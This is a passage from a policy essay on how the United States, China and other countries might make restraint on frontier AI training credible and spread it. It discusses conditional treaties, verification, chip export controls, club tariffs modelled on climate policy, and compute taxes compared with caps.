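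Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would regulate all training above a compute threshold, including military projects. Public bodies such as the national AI safety institutes would test models during development, and governments would have to ensure that development paused if these bodies found an unacceptable risk. The pause would therefore depend on that finding, not on another country's decision to join, although the treaty would need both the United States and China as members to be effective.

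This design could make signing easier, because a government that thinks its models are safe expects to give up little. It also avoids a long pause that later proves unnecessary. But the United States and China would each have a strong reason to find their own models acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science and quote the British institute's view that its tests can't certify a system as safe. They also expect that the institutes will have to accept one another's results, since each may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. China would therefore have to trust an American finding that an American model was safe, and vice versa.

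A national law could combine a risk condition with a matching rule. It could require American companies to pause after a dangerous test result, and extend the pause if China accepted the same test for its own companies. The initial pause would protect Americans whatever China did, and the United States could still offer the extension in negotiations.

### Letting rivals see the restraint

A government can open its own industry to inspection without a treaty. Each step toward doing so would make an American limit easier to believe, but some steps would reveal information that China could use.

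The easiest step is to publish totals for compute use and chip sales. Scholefield and colleagues recommend that cloud companies report their customers' compute use to a designated authority and that chip companies report their sales. The government could go further and publish the national totals without naming customers. It could also publish the locations and electricity use of large data centres, so foreign analysts could compare them with satellite and infrared images. Rivals can already see many of these buildings, though precise details might help a saboteur.

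Inspecting data centres would give better evidence but would also reveal more, including how companies protect their equipment. To limit this, a neutral organisation could inspect the records and publish only whether the company had complied. Examining models is riskier still, because full access includes a model's weights, and an inspector who copied them would have the model. The United States could let its own institute or a trusted third party examine the models, but China would then have to take their word for the results.

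Patell and Guest point out that outsiders would need to check both that known systems comply with the promise and that there are no secret ones. Opening a few data centres helps only with the known systems. Ruling out secret ones might mean keeping track of most of the country's advanced chips, which is a particular problem for the United States because it has so many. Given a nine-to-one advantage in compute, the United States could roughly match China's total with a hidden programme using just 11% of its own.

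Congress could also address suspicion about military projects. The Pentagon runs its most sensitive work in Special Access Programs, and it can restrict information about some of them to a handful of people in Congress. Patell and Guest suggest no longer allowing this restriction for AI-derived weapons. A training limit could similarly forbid the Pentagon to train frontier models in programs with restricted reporting. China couldn't inspect the Pentagon's programs, but more members of Congress would know about them and could object to a violation.

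Access to data centres is valuable to a rival, so the United States needn't offer all of it at once. Schelling describes two parties who each want to give a million dollars to charity if the other does. They can split the money into small payments, so that neither risks more than one payment. The United States could open one data centre for three months and open more if China did the same. If China's response was disappointing, the harm to US security would be small.

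### Who could undo the limit?

An American president could announce a limit by executive order within days, but a successor could revoke it just as quickly, as President Trump did with President Biden's order on AI. An order also needs legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills because no law had authorised it.

A statute is harder to undo, because a president needs Congress to repeal it. But the president can still decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance, a Chinese company, to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. Officials in Beijing will know that case well. A training limit would be more durable if Congress let others, such as state governments, sue when the federal government failed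 to apply it.

US courts would probably accept a limit that depends on what other countries do. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to suspend duty-free imports from countries he found were charging unreasonable duties on American products. An AI law could likewise change when the president found that China had adopted or broken a limit. But a president who opposed the limit could use this power to end it, so Congress might prefer to have an independent body decide.

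Elections limit how believable a country's restraint can be. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A training limit might have stronger support because it also protects Americans, so abandoning it would upset people who fear AI as well as those who value the country's reputation. A matching rule may also survive a change of government better than an unconditional limit, because opponents couldn't object that it binds the United States even if China races ahead.

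Company pledges are easier to withdraw than laws. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No regulator had to approve the change, and Anthropic faced no penalty except perhaps some damage to its reputation.

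The new policy also makes Anthropic's willingness to pause depend on the wrong thing, its lead over rivals, so they can weaken that restraint just by catching up. Under a matching rule, a company or country restrains itself more when its rivals are more careful. A law binding every American developer would stop them from using one another's pauses to get ahead, but it wouldn't stop foreign competitors from doing so.

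## Can outsiders be made to lose more by staying out than by joining?

A matching rule rewards a country that limits its own AI training, but a country that refuses loses only the extra restraint others might have shown in return. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a climate policy should use tariffs to penalise those without one. Several proposals for AI follow the same reasoning but rely more on restricting access to chips than on tariffs.

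### How a tariff changes the sums

Without penalties, free-riding keeps voluntary coalitions small, as in Barrett's coalition of three. In Nordhaus's club, members agree on a minimum carbon price at home and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred this to a tariff on each product's carbon content, because carbon content is hard to measure and such a tariff would affect too little trade to persuade a government to join.

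In the earlier ten-country example, leaving the full coalition raises a country's gain from 50 to 81.5, so the country stays only if leaving brings a penalty of at least 31.5. For a coalition of k countries, the penalty must be at least

(k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

A leaver faces tariffs from all k − 1 remaining members. If each member's tariff takes τ from the leaver, the total penalty is (k − 1)τ, and the coalition holds if

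τ ≥ (k − 3)/2.

A tariff that takes 1 unit from an outsider can keep five countries in the club, and one that takes 3.5 can keep all ten. The same condition determines whether an outsider gains by joining, so with a high enough tariff the club grows until it includes everyone.

Nordhaus estimated the effect with a model of the world economy divided into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region did more than its own interest required. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or 3% brought in all or nearly all of them. At $50, the tariff had to be about 5%, and at $100, even a 10% tariff, the highest he tried, fell well short of full participation. A club can therefore enforce a moderate obligation much more easily than a severe one. If the same is true of AI, a club could enforce pacing more easily than a pause.

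His results depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Without retaliation, a small tariff slightly benefits the country that imposes it, because foreign exporters lower their prices to keep their customers, so members are willing to carry out the threat. But in April 2025, President Trump raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%, and China responded by raising its own tariffs and restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the retaliation as massive and effective, and says Trump backed down.

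Trade law is another obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings and to treat one another alike, and a club tariff would break both promises unless an exception applied. Nordhaus wanted to amend trade law to permit the penalty and forbid retaliation, but the countries facing the penalty would have little reason to agree. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that broke the rules could avoid a final ruling for years.

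A tariff of a few percent is also too small to deter a government that expects AI to determine the balance of power. American imports from China were worth roughly $440 billion in 2024, so a 5% tariff would have raised at most $22 billion. By comparison, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that America's biggest technology companies alone will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year.

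### Three precedents

The Montreal Protocol used a narrower penalty. From 1990 its members stopped importing the main CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they stopped exporting these CFCs to them. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member that already met the protocol's limits could ask for an exemption.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. South Korea, an exporter of cars and appliances, joined in 1992. Taiwan couldn't join because of its diplomatic status, but it followed the rules. The protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members probably influenced both. China and India also had a financial reason to join, since the members had set up a fund in 1990 that would grow from $160 million to as much as $240 million if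 they did. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, but it's difficult to tell how much was due to the trade restrictions and how much to the money. Members hardly ever had to enforce the restrictions against a major economy, because the main producers had already joined and an outsider had few other places to buy or sell.

The European Union had much less success with airlines. From January 2012 it required every airline using its airports to hold permits for emissions from the whole flight, including the part outside Europe. More than 20 governments met in Moscow that February to plan countermeasures. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission and held up orders for Airbus planes. In November the US Congress authorised the government to shield American airlines from the scheme, and the EU suspended it for flights to and from other continents.

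The UN's aviation agency adopted a global scheme in 2016. It requires airlines to buy offsets only for emissions above a baseline, and participation was voluntary until 2027. Europe's threat probably hastened the agreement, but other countries accepted a far weaker rule than Europe's. Europe had acted alone in trying to charge everyone else, and the other countries could hurt Airbus more easily than Europe could hurt them.

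The Union's carbon border charge has lasted longer. It covers imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have reported emissions since October 2023. The charge has applied since January 2026, though importers buy the first certificates only in 2027. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad, so a foreign government can collect the money itself by setting its own carbon price.

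Some countries have moved toward carbon pricing. Turkey, which sends about two-fifths of its exports to the European Union, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading. In March 2025 China extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium, all of which the European charge covers. But China had planned a wider market for years, and its carbon price in 2025 was less than a fifth of the European one. The United States still has no national carbon price and has pressed for concessions for its companies, and Russia filed a complaint at the WTO. The charge seems to have sped up carbon pricing in countries that already had reasons to want it, but there is little sign that it has persuaded any unwilling country to adopt it.

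### Who holds which lever in AI?

Chips are more like CFCs than like airline flights, because a few countries control the supply. Club members could therefore withhold the chips an outsider needs for frontier training.

| Holder | Lever | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, cloud services, access to leading models | Smuggling, Chinese retaliation, frequent policy changes |
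| Netherlands | Advanced lithography machines and their maintenance | China's efforts to build its own |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of almost all advanced AI chips | Dependence on American protection |
| China | Refined rare earths, data centre components | New suppliers elsewhere, over several years |
| European Union | Access to its market | Developers can keep a product out of Europe |

The American lead in AI chips gives the United States strong leverage for now. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and cited an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* predicts that China won't make a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, until late 2027.

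In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to curb the chip smuggling and overseas rental that let Chinese companies partly escape these limits. It requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, caps the computing power that Chinese companies can rent overseas, and makes it harder for them to have chips made at foreign factories. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute, and warns that the rental business could move to data centres in the United States, which the cap doesn't cover.

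The early effects of the new controls look substantial. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13% in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion piece, relays a Reuters report that the controls are already slowing Chinese progress. After only a few weeks, it is too early to tell whether Chinese companies will find another way around them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that export controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, but provide no means of doing so.

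The Netherlands and Taiwan depend on American technology and security, so they are unlikely to use their leverage against Washington. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, the Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment within a year. That unilateral measure did bring others in, but it restricted a rival, and the countries that followed were allies. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, describes a bill that would make the pressure explicit by giving allies 150 days to show progress on matching American rules. After that, the United States would claim jurisdiction over foreign products made with its technology.

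Maintenance of chipmaking equipment is a less familiar source of leverage. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, notes that China's new lithography machines are not ready for production, but that American and allied companies speed up the machines' development by continuing to service equipment in China. South Korea also has leverage because two of the three leading makers of memory for AI chips are Korean.

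China can retaliate, since it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* also quotes Kyle Chan's observation that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the looser American chip policy of late 2025 to fear of disrupted trade. So if the United States led a club against China, each country could damage the other, unlike in Nordhaus's club.

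### Could European rules spread by themselves?

The European Union hosts less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so it has little frontier training to limit, but it does have a large market. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread abroad through that market. Companies that have to meet a strict European standard often apply it everywhere, because making one product is cheaper than making several. They may then ask their own governments to adopt the same rule, so that domestic competitors have to meet it too.

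The effect is strongest when a company can't afford to leave the European market and can't easily make a separate product for it. These conditions hold only partly for the EU AI Act. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if they offer the models in Europe, wherever the models were trained. These duties took effect in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

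Since a company usually trains one model for the whole world, the tests and documents it prepares for Europe also cover the version it sells elsewhere. Some governments have adopted laws similar to the EU's, and South Korea's took effect in January 2026. But it isn't clear how much of the similarity is due to the EU's influence. Belfield (2024) recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that President Biden's executive order and a draft Chinese law also used compute thresholds, and that the American order came before the final European text.

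A European limit on training would be much less likely to spread than a duty to test. A developer could train the forbidden model in Texas and not sell it in Europe. Meta did something similar in 2024, when uncertainty about the rules led it to withhold from European users a model that could process images. The European Union would lose access to the model, but the danger from training it would be the same.

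Governments could instead ban AI services from countries without limits, but that would hurt their own companies. Tech Policy Press lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Perplexity among American users of Chinese models, which account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Open weights also make a ban harder to enforce. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained, and customs officers can't stop people from downloading it. A government could keep such a model out of banks and public offices, but probably not off every private computer.

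### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose applying this kind of pressure to China. They assume that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The United States would give up the threat in return for Chinese restraint, an exchange described in the article's subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*.

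Throttling would slow China's AI progress by cutting off chips and other inputs it needs. Gan's game helps to show how much this would have to achieve. Suppose throttling means that a racing follower wins strategic control only with probability w, and otherwise gets none of it. Its payoff from racing against a paused leader, originally 3.2, becomes

0.8 × (1 + 4w) − 0.8 = 3.2w.

Pausing too is worth 2.5, so the follower prefers to pause once w falls below 78%. But this threshold assumes that a joint pause gives each side half the control. If the deal preserved the American lead and gave China only a quarter, pausing would be worth 0.9 × (1 + 1) − 0.2 = 1.6, and throttling would have to reduce w below 50%. Pressure can therefore partly substitute for generosity, but the United States must threaten more damage the more unequal the deal is.

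Goldstein and Salib's premise about second place seems reasonable. alesziegler, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects that China would accept a ceiling on capabilities only if the United States had the same one. A common ceiling would let China catch up before it had to stop, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium.

The United States would also have to act in the right order. It would first have to show that it could throttle China, then say exactly what Chinese limit would prevent this and commit itself to the matching American limit. It would then have to stop the pressure if China complied, or carry out the threat despite retaliation if China didn't. A government that applies full pressure from the start can only offer to ease it later.

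This is roughly the present situation, and recent policy has made relief from export controls harder to use as a bargaining tool. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, which it had previously refused to let China buy. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, report the conditions: a third party tests the chips in the United States, sales to China can't exceed half of domestic sales, and the US Treasury takes 25%. None of these concerned Chinese AI training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that Trump didn't seem to have received anything from China in return for allowing the sales.

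Beijing then approved purchases only in exceptional circumstances, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Those companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, so they would clearly welcome relief from chip controls, but their government may not value it enough to accept a training limit in exchange. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* reports that chip controls weren't on the agenda when the two presidents met in September 2026, and argues that both governments see AI capability as too important to trade.

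Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how tighter controls would change the balance of computing power. The figures below are estimated ratios of the American stock of compute to all the compute available to Chinese companies.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, with Chinese companies renting from American providers | 7 | 5 | 3 |
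| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Each doubling of the compute advantage adds a little over three months to the American lead, on IFP's figures. Strict enforcement would therefore add about two and a half months in 2027. By 2030 it would add nearly six months if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only two or three if it grew quickly. This rough conversion suggests that throttling could help the United States in a negotiation but is unlikely to remove China from the race, particularly if pressure makes China build its own chips sooner. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls have raised Chinese costs, but developers have adapted with more efficient models and software.

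Chip export controls that the United States can adjust would suit a bargain better than a ban. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own and capping their number, to keep the American advantage at a fixed, favourable level. That proposal is meant to manage competition, but the United States could also raise the cap if China limited its AI training and lower it if China didn't.

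### Countries outside an agreement

China might stay out of an agreement, but even if it reached one with the United States, the two would still have to deal with other countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team has worked out what its proposed ban on developing superintelligence would mean for countries that don't join.

Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for approved uses. Poorer members would also receive technical help, and the founding countries would pay most of the early monitoring costs. Without these benefits, small countries may stay out simply to avoid the expense of taking part.

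Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and the machines for making them. Members would ban AI services developed in nonmember countries and could restrict raw materials and other trade. They would forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, so a laboratory couldn't avoid the ban by moving abroad. If an outsider still came close to superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and finally to seizing or destroying hardware.

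The team expects outsiders to weaken over time as their chips wear out and become obsolete. A member that leaves would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, so it couldn't stockpile chips inside the agreement and then leave to race. Belfield had earlier proposed a milder version, a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries with internationally certified regulation could import the best chips.

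These penalties would work best on countries that can't make their own chips, which is nearly all of them. Their weakness is that they depend on China and the United States having already joined, which is the hardest part. The team thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient. It expects that a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would leave outsiders virtually unable to make the best hardware. Without China, the coalition would face an outsider that makes chips, has nuclear weapons and controls most rare earths, and threats to seize or destroy hardware there could start a war.

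Penalties for staying out might also frighten countries away from the coalition. A medium-sized country that joined would depend on the United States and China for computing power, and both would decide which uses to approve. *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI*, in The Business Times, argues that countries forced to choose between the two powers may switch to cheaper and more open Chinese models. If China joined the coalition, that choice would disappear, along with much of the competition that gives smaller countries bargaining power.

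An October 2026 report by an interdisciplinary group offers a way to share chips without sharing the ability to train. Its "hardwired pause" would halt production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips that can only run approved models. Three members of the group, all Berkeley professors, explain in Mint that a manufacturer could build a model's design and weights into the chip. Such chips already exist, but few customers want them because better models keep replacing the old ones. A pause would make these chips more attractive, and they would gradually replace today's chips. The professors think the pause could last a decade or more.

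Club members could freely offer inference-only chips as a reward to countries that promise not to train. A country could use ordinary AI chips to break that promise. Inference-only chips give it most of the economic benefit with much less of that risk, though it could still distil an approved model into another one on older hardware.

The professors list several conditions that no country could meet alone. Inspectors would need a thorough census of the chips already in use, and governments would have to monitor the factories closely. Regulators would also have to stop the makers of the approved models from exploiting a monopoly. China might object most to that monopoly if the models built into the chips were American. Chinese factories could keep making chips that train models, so the plan would slow other countries first and China only once it agreed.

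### Does restraint at home justify restrictions abroad?

The United States has been telling China to do without advanced chips while using them to build ever larger AI systems. If it limited its own training, it could argue that it was only asking other countries to accept a rule it had already accepted.

Trade law gives this argument some support. The United States made its own shrimp boats use devices that let turtles escape from nets, and banned shrimp from countries without a similar rule. In 1998 the WTO ruled against the ban because of how American officials had applied it, giving some countries more time and help than others. In 2001 it accepted a revised version, after the United States had tried to negotiate and agreed to recognise equally effective foreign programmes. In 2014 China lost a case over its quotas on rare-earth exports, which it said conserved a scarce resource. The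 judges found that it hadn't restricted domestic users even-handedly.

AI chips would fall under different exceptions, probably the one for national security. But a country that restrains others and not itself would still look as if it is protecting an advantage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, has drawn this complaint for decades, and India has called it "nuclear apartheid". Nearly every country joined anyway, so unequal rules can spread, but India, which objected most loudly, built its own nuclear weapons.

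China's suspicions about AI are similar. Amodei's plan combines pacing with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that this would freeze the race while America was ahead, and that Beijing read it that way. The experts Qi quoted also warned that such thinking could split the global supply chain. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the person replied. One remark proves little about official thinking, but it shows that even a limit on both sides can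 look like a trap.

There is a serious case for combining pacing with controls. As Rhodium Group summarises it, supporters believe the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. Without controls, an American limit might be too risky to adopt. But to Beijing, a control that protects a temporary American limit looks the same as one meant to keep China behind forever.

One can tell them apart by asking what would end the control. The Montreal Protocol's members exempted outsiders that met its limits, so the penalty was clearly about ozone. American chip controls began in 2022, years before anyone in Washington seriously considered limiting American training, and no Chinese training limit would lift them. China therefore has little reason to think that restraining its laboratories would bring better treatment. A Council on Foreign Relations article that favours combining talks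 with pressure raises the opposite worry. Its author doubts that China would keep robust safety commitments, and if it didn't, easing the controls would give chips to a country still racing to advance its AI.

A staged exchange would reduce both risks. Washington could leave the existing controls unchanged when it limited its own training, then publish a schedule of the relief China would get for each step that inspectors verified. Chips for running models could come first, and training chips much later or never. Any breach would cancel the next delivery. China could make its rare-earth licences conditional in the same way, so that each government had something to lose.

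Washington's record will make such a schedule hard to believe. It banned Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in April 2025, allowed it a few months later, opened the way for the stronger H200 that December and tightened the rules on rented chips in November 2026. Lawfare notes that the United States long refused to negotiate over security controls but now treats them as a flexible tool of trade policy. That makes a trade possible in principle. But if a president can allow chip sales for a share of the revenue and then cut off access after a scandal, Chinese officials may doubt that limiting their own training would much change what they can buy.

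## Would a price on training spread better than a limit?

The members of Nordhaus's climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price rather than a cap on emissions. An AI club could likewise agree on a price for training compute, and one country could introduce such a price before any club exists.

### How a training tax would work

A corrective tax charges people for harm they cause to others and would otherwise ignore. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in 1920. The rate should equal the expected harm from one more unit of the activity. For frontier training, the unit could be 10^18 FLOP. The developer would pay, and its cloud provider could meter the compute. The tax would have to cover experiments and post-training as well as pre-training.

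Suppose that $1 buys 10^18 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1 billion. Suppose also that the run adds a 1-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $50 trillion. The expected harm is $500 million, which gives a rate of $0.50 per 10^18 FLOP and raises the cost of the run by half. All these numbers are assumptions, and the result depends mostly on the risk:

| Added chance of catastrophe | Tax on the run | Rate per 10^18 FLOP | Total cost of the run |
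|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $50 million | $0.05 | $1.05 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 million | $0.50 | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50 | $51 billion |

The tax in the last row is in effect a ban. People who favour a pause usually put the risk even higher, so for them the choice between a correctly set tax and a ban hardly matters. If a quarter of the damage fell on the United States and the US government counted only that share, it would set the tax in the middle row at $125 million instead of $500 million.

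At the middle rate, a developer with a fixed budget of $1 billion could buy only two-thirds as much compute. Each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months by IFP's figures, so the tax would set this developer back about two months. A developer with plenty of cash could pay the $500 million tax and train at full size. Better algorithms would weaken the tax over time, as they weaken a cap, unless the government kept raising the rate.

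### The other compute taxes

Most of the AI taxes that politicians discussed in 2026 were meant instead to replace the wages and tax revenue that automation might destroy. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes several. Amodei and Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, each proposed a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Senator Mark Kelly wanted AI companies to contribute to a fund for workers. None of the three had settled the details, and by May nobody had introduced an AI tax bill in Congress.

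Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, point out that a tax can't both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money, so one that raises a lot probably isn't slowing AI much. A corrective tax avoids this conflict because raising revenue isn't its goal. A shrinking tax base is then a sign of success, unless it shrinks only because training has become more efficient.

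A token tax would be a poor substitute for a training tax because it raises the cost of serving customers but not the cost of training, which is the opposite of the AI Futures Project's approach.

### Would a border charge keep training at home?

The main objection to a price on training is that training would move elsewhere. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, published by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, predicts that a tax would redirect investment abroad without slowing global AI development. It notes that AI companies are already looking for data centre sites in Brazil and Mexico because of resistance in the United States, and that the United Arab Emirates wants to become a hub.

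These examples concern where companies build, and they stem from opposition to construction. A tax on training alone wouldn't obstruct construction, and the shortage of chips would limit relocation, as it would under a cap. Still, saving $500 million is a good reason to move a single run, and sending data to a foreign data centre is far easier than moving a steel furnace. The United States could remove that reason by taxing American companies wherever they train.

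If the United States taxed only domestic training, foreign developers could train untaxed and then compete with American companies for American customers. A border charge could address this. A foreign company that sold AI services in the United States would pay the American rate on the training behind them, minus any training tax it had paid at home. The European Union's carbon border charge similarly deducts carbon prices already paid abroad.

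But each tonne of steel causes its own emissions, while a developer trains a model once and then sells it everywhere. The simplest solution is to charge in proportion to sales. If a foreign developer trained a model with 10^27 FLOP and earned a fifth of its revenue in the United States, it would owe a fifth of the $500 million tax, or $100 million. The other four-fifths of its training would go untaxed, so the charge would protect American companies at home but not in other markets. It would have little effect on a Chinese company with few American customers, and none on a military programme.

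Measuring the training is harder than dividing it up. Nothing in a model's answers reveals how many operations went into it, so customs officials would depend on the developer's records, which a foreign government might refuse to let them inspect. They would also have to decide what to count:

- A developer may run hundreds of experiments and failed runs before the final one.
- A model distilled from another needs little compute of its own, although the original may have needed a great deal.
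- If an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and sells access to it, there is no foreign seller to charge.

Officials could estimate the compute used to train a model from its performance and charge for that amount unless the developer proved that it had used less. This would reward openness, but an efficient developer that wanted to keep its methods secret would pay too much. Trade agreements also limit the form of the charge. In their 2018 agreement, the United States, Mexico and Canada promised not to put customs duties on digital products, though each may levy internal taxes on them. The charge would therefore have to be part of a tax that domestic developers also pay.

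### When is a limit safer than a price?

Governments don't know in advance how much restraint will cost companies. A cap fixes the amount of restraint and leaves its cost uncertain, while a tax fixes the cost of the last unit and leaves the amount uncertain. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out which mistake is worse. The advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

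σ²(C″ − |B″|) / 2C″².

Here σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, C″ is how fast the marginal cost rises with more restraint, and |B″| is how fast the marginal benefit falls. A price is better if C″ is larger than |B″|.

For example, suppose C″ is 1 and the marginal cost turns out to be 2 higher or 2 lower than expected. Under a tax, companies then restrain themselves by 2 units less or more than planned. This flexibility saves 2 on average. If |B″| is 0.5, the unpredictability of restraint costs society 1, so the tax is better by 1. If |B″| is 3, it costs society 6, so the cap is better by 4.

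If the danger rises sharply past some level of capability, |B″| is very large near that level, which favours a cap. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for planes would be efficient in one sense, but getting too few would be disastrous.

However, nobody knows what level of AI capability is dangerous, which weakens the case for a cap. If the threshold could be anywhere within a hundredfold range of training compute, each extra unit of restraint within that range reduces the expected harm by a similar amount. Expected harm then doesn't rise sharply at any particular level of compute that a cap could keep training below.

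Another part of Weitzman's analysis restores much of the case for a limit. Uncertainty about the benefit doesn't affect the choice unless the benefit and the cost tend to rise together. With AI they probably do, because a discovery that makes training more profitable also makes restraint more expensive and the resulting models more dangerous. Under a tax, companies would train more just when the danger was greatest. If the marginal benefit in the first example rose and fell by 2 with the cost, the tax would go from being better than the limit by 1 to being worse by 3.

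Prices work better than limits when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because a tax leads those who can cut cheaply to cut most. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar chips and methods. Weitzman also notes that prices compare less well when a pass-or-fail test is cheap but continuous measurement is expensive. Checking that a training run stayed below a ceiling may well be easier than counting every operation a company performs.

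For these reasons, a cap is safer than a tax against a sudden catastrophe, though capping compute doesn't determine exactly how capable models become either. A government could also tax all large training runs and ban those above a ceiling set well below the level that worries it most.

### One price instead of many quotas

The argument for a price is stronger in negotiations. Each country wants a loose quota for itself and strict ones for everybody else, so talks among ten countries involve ten disputed numbers. Weitzman (2013), in *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?*, proposed negotiating a single price that binds everyone. A country that argues for a higher price accepts a higher cost itself but also gets more restraint from all the others. He called this an automatic "countervailing force" against free-riding.

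The earlier ten-country example shows how strong the force can be. In it, q units of restraint cost a country q²/2 and are worth q to every country. If a country sets a price p, its companies restrain themselves until their marginal cost equals p, so q = p. The country doesn't lose the tax, because its treasury keeps the money. A country choosing a price only for itself gains p − p²/2 from its choice, which is highest at p = 1. If its choice binds all ten, it gains 10p − p²/2, which is highest at p = 10. All ten would therefore vote for 10, and each would gain 50 instead of the 9.5 it gets when they act separately.

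Countries would disagree about the best price. Weitzman (2016), in *On a World Climate Assembly and the Social Cost of Carbon*, imagines setting the price by a worldwide majority vote. The result would be close to efficient if the typical voter's benefit from restraint were close to the average.

In *How to design climate negotiations*, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) summarise the principle as "I will if you will". They doubt that individual pledges with reviews, the approach later adopted in Paris, can overcome free-riding. In *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft add that a single price is an obvious number for negotiators to settle on. Each government could meet it with a tax, tradable permits or a mix of both.

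A uniform price can burden poorer countries more. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, which outlines Weitzman's approach, suggests that rich countries help pay for clean technology in poorer ones. In AI, a uniform price would favour the developers with the most money. Chinese AI companies earn far less than their American rivals, so the same price per operation might hold them back more and preserve the American lead.

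A price also saves little negotiation when only two countries matter, since they have only two quotas to discuss. A cap can be a common commitment too, if both countries accept the same ceiling or the same percentage cut. Weitzman's argument depends on each country's choice binding the others. A tax that one country adopts alone has no such effect, unless that country promises to raise its rate when others match it.

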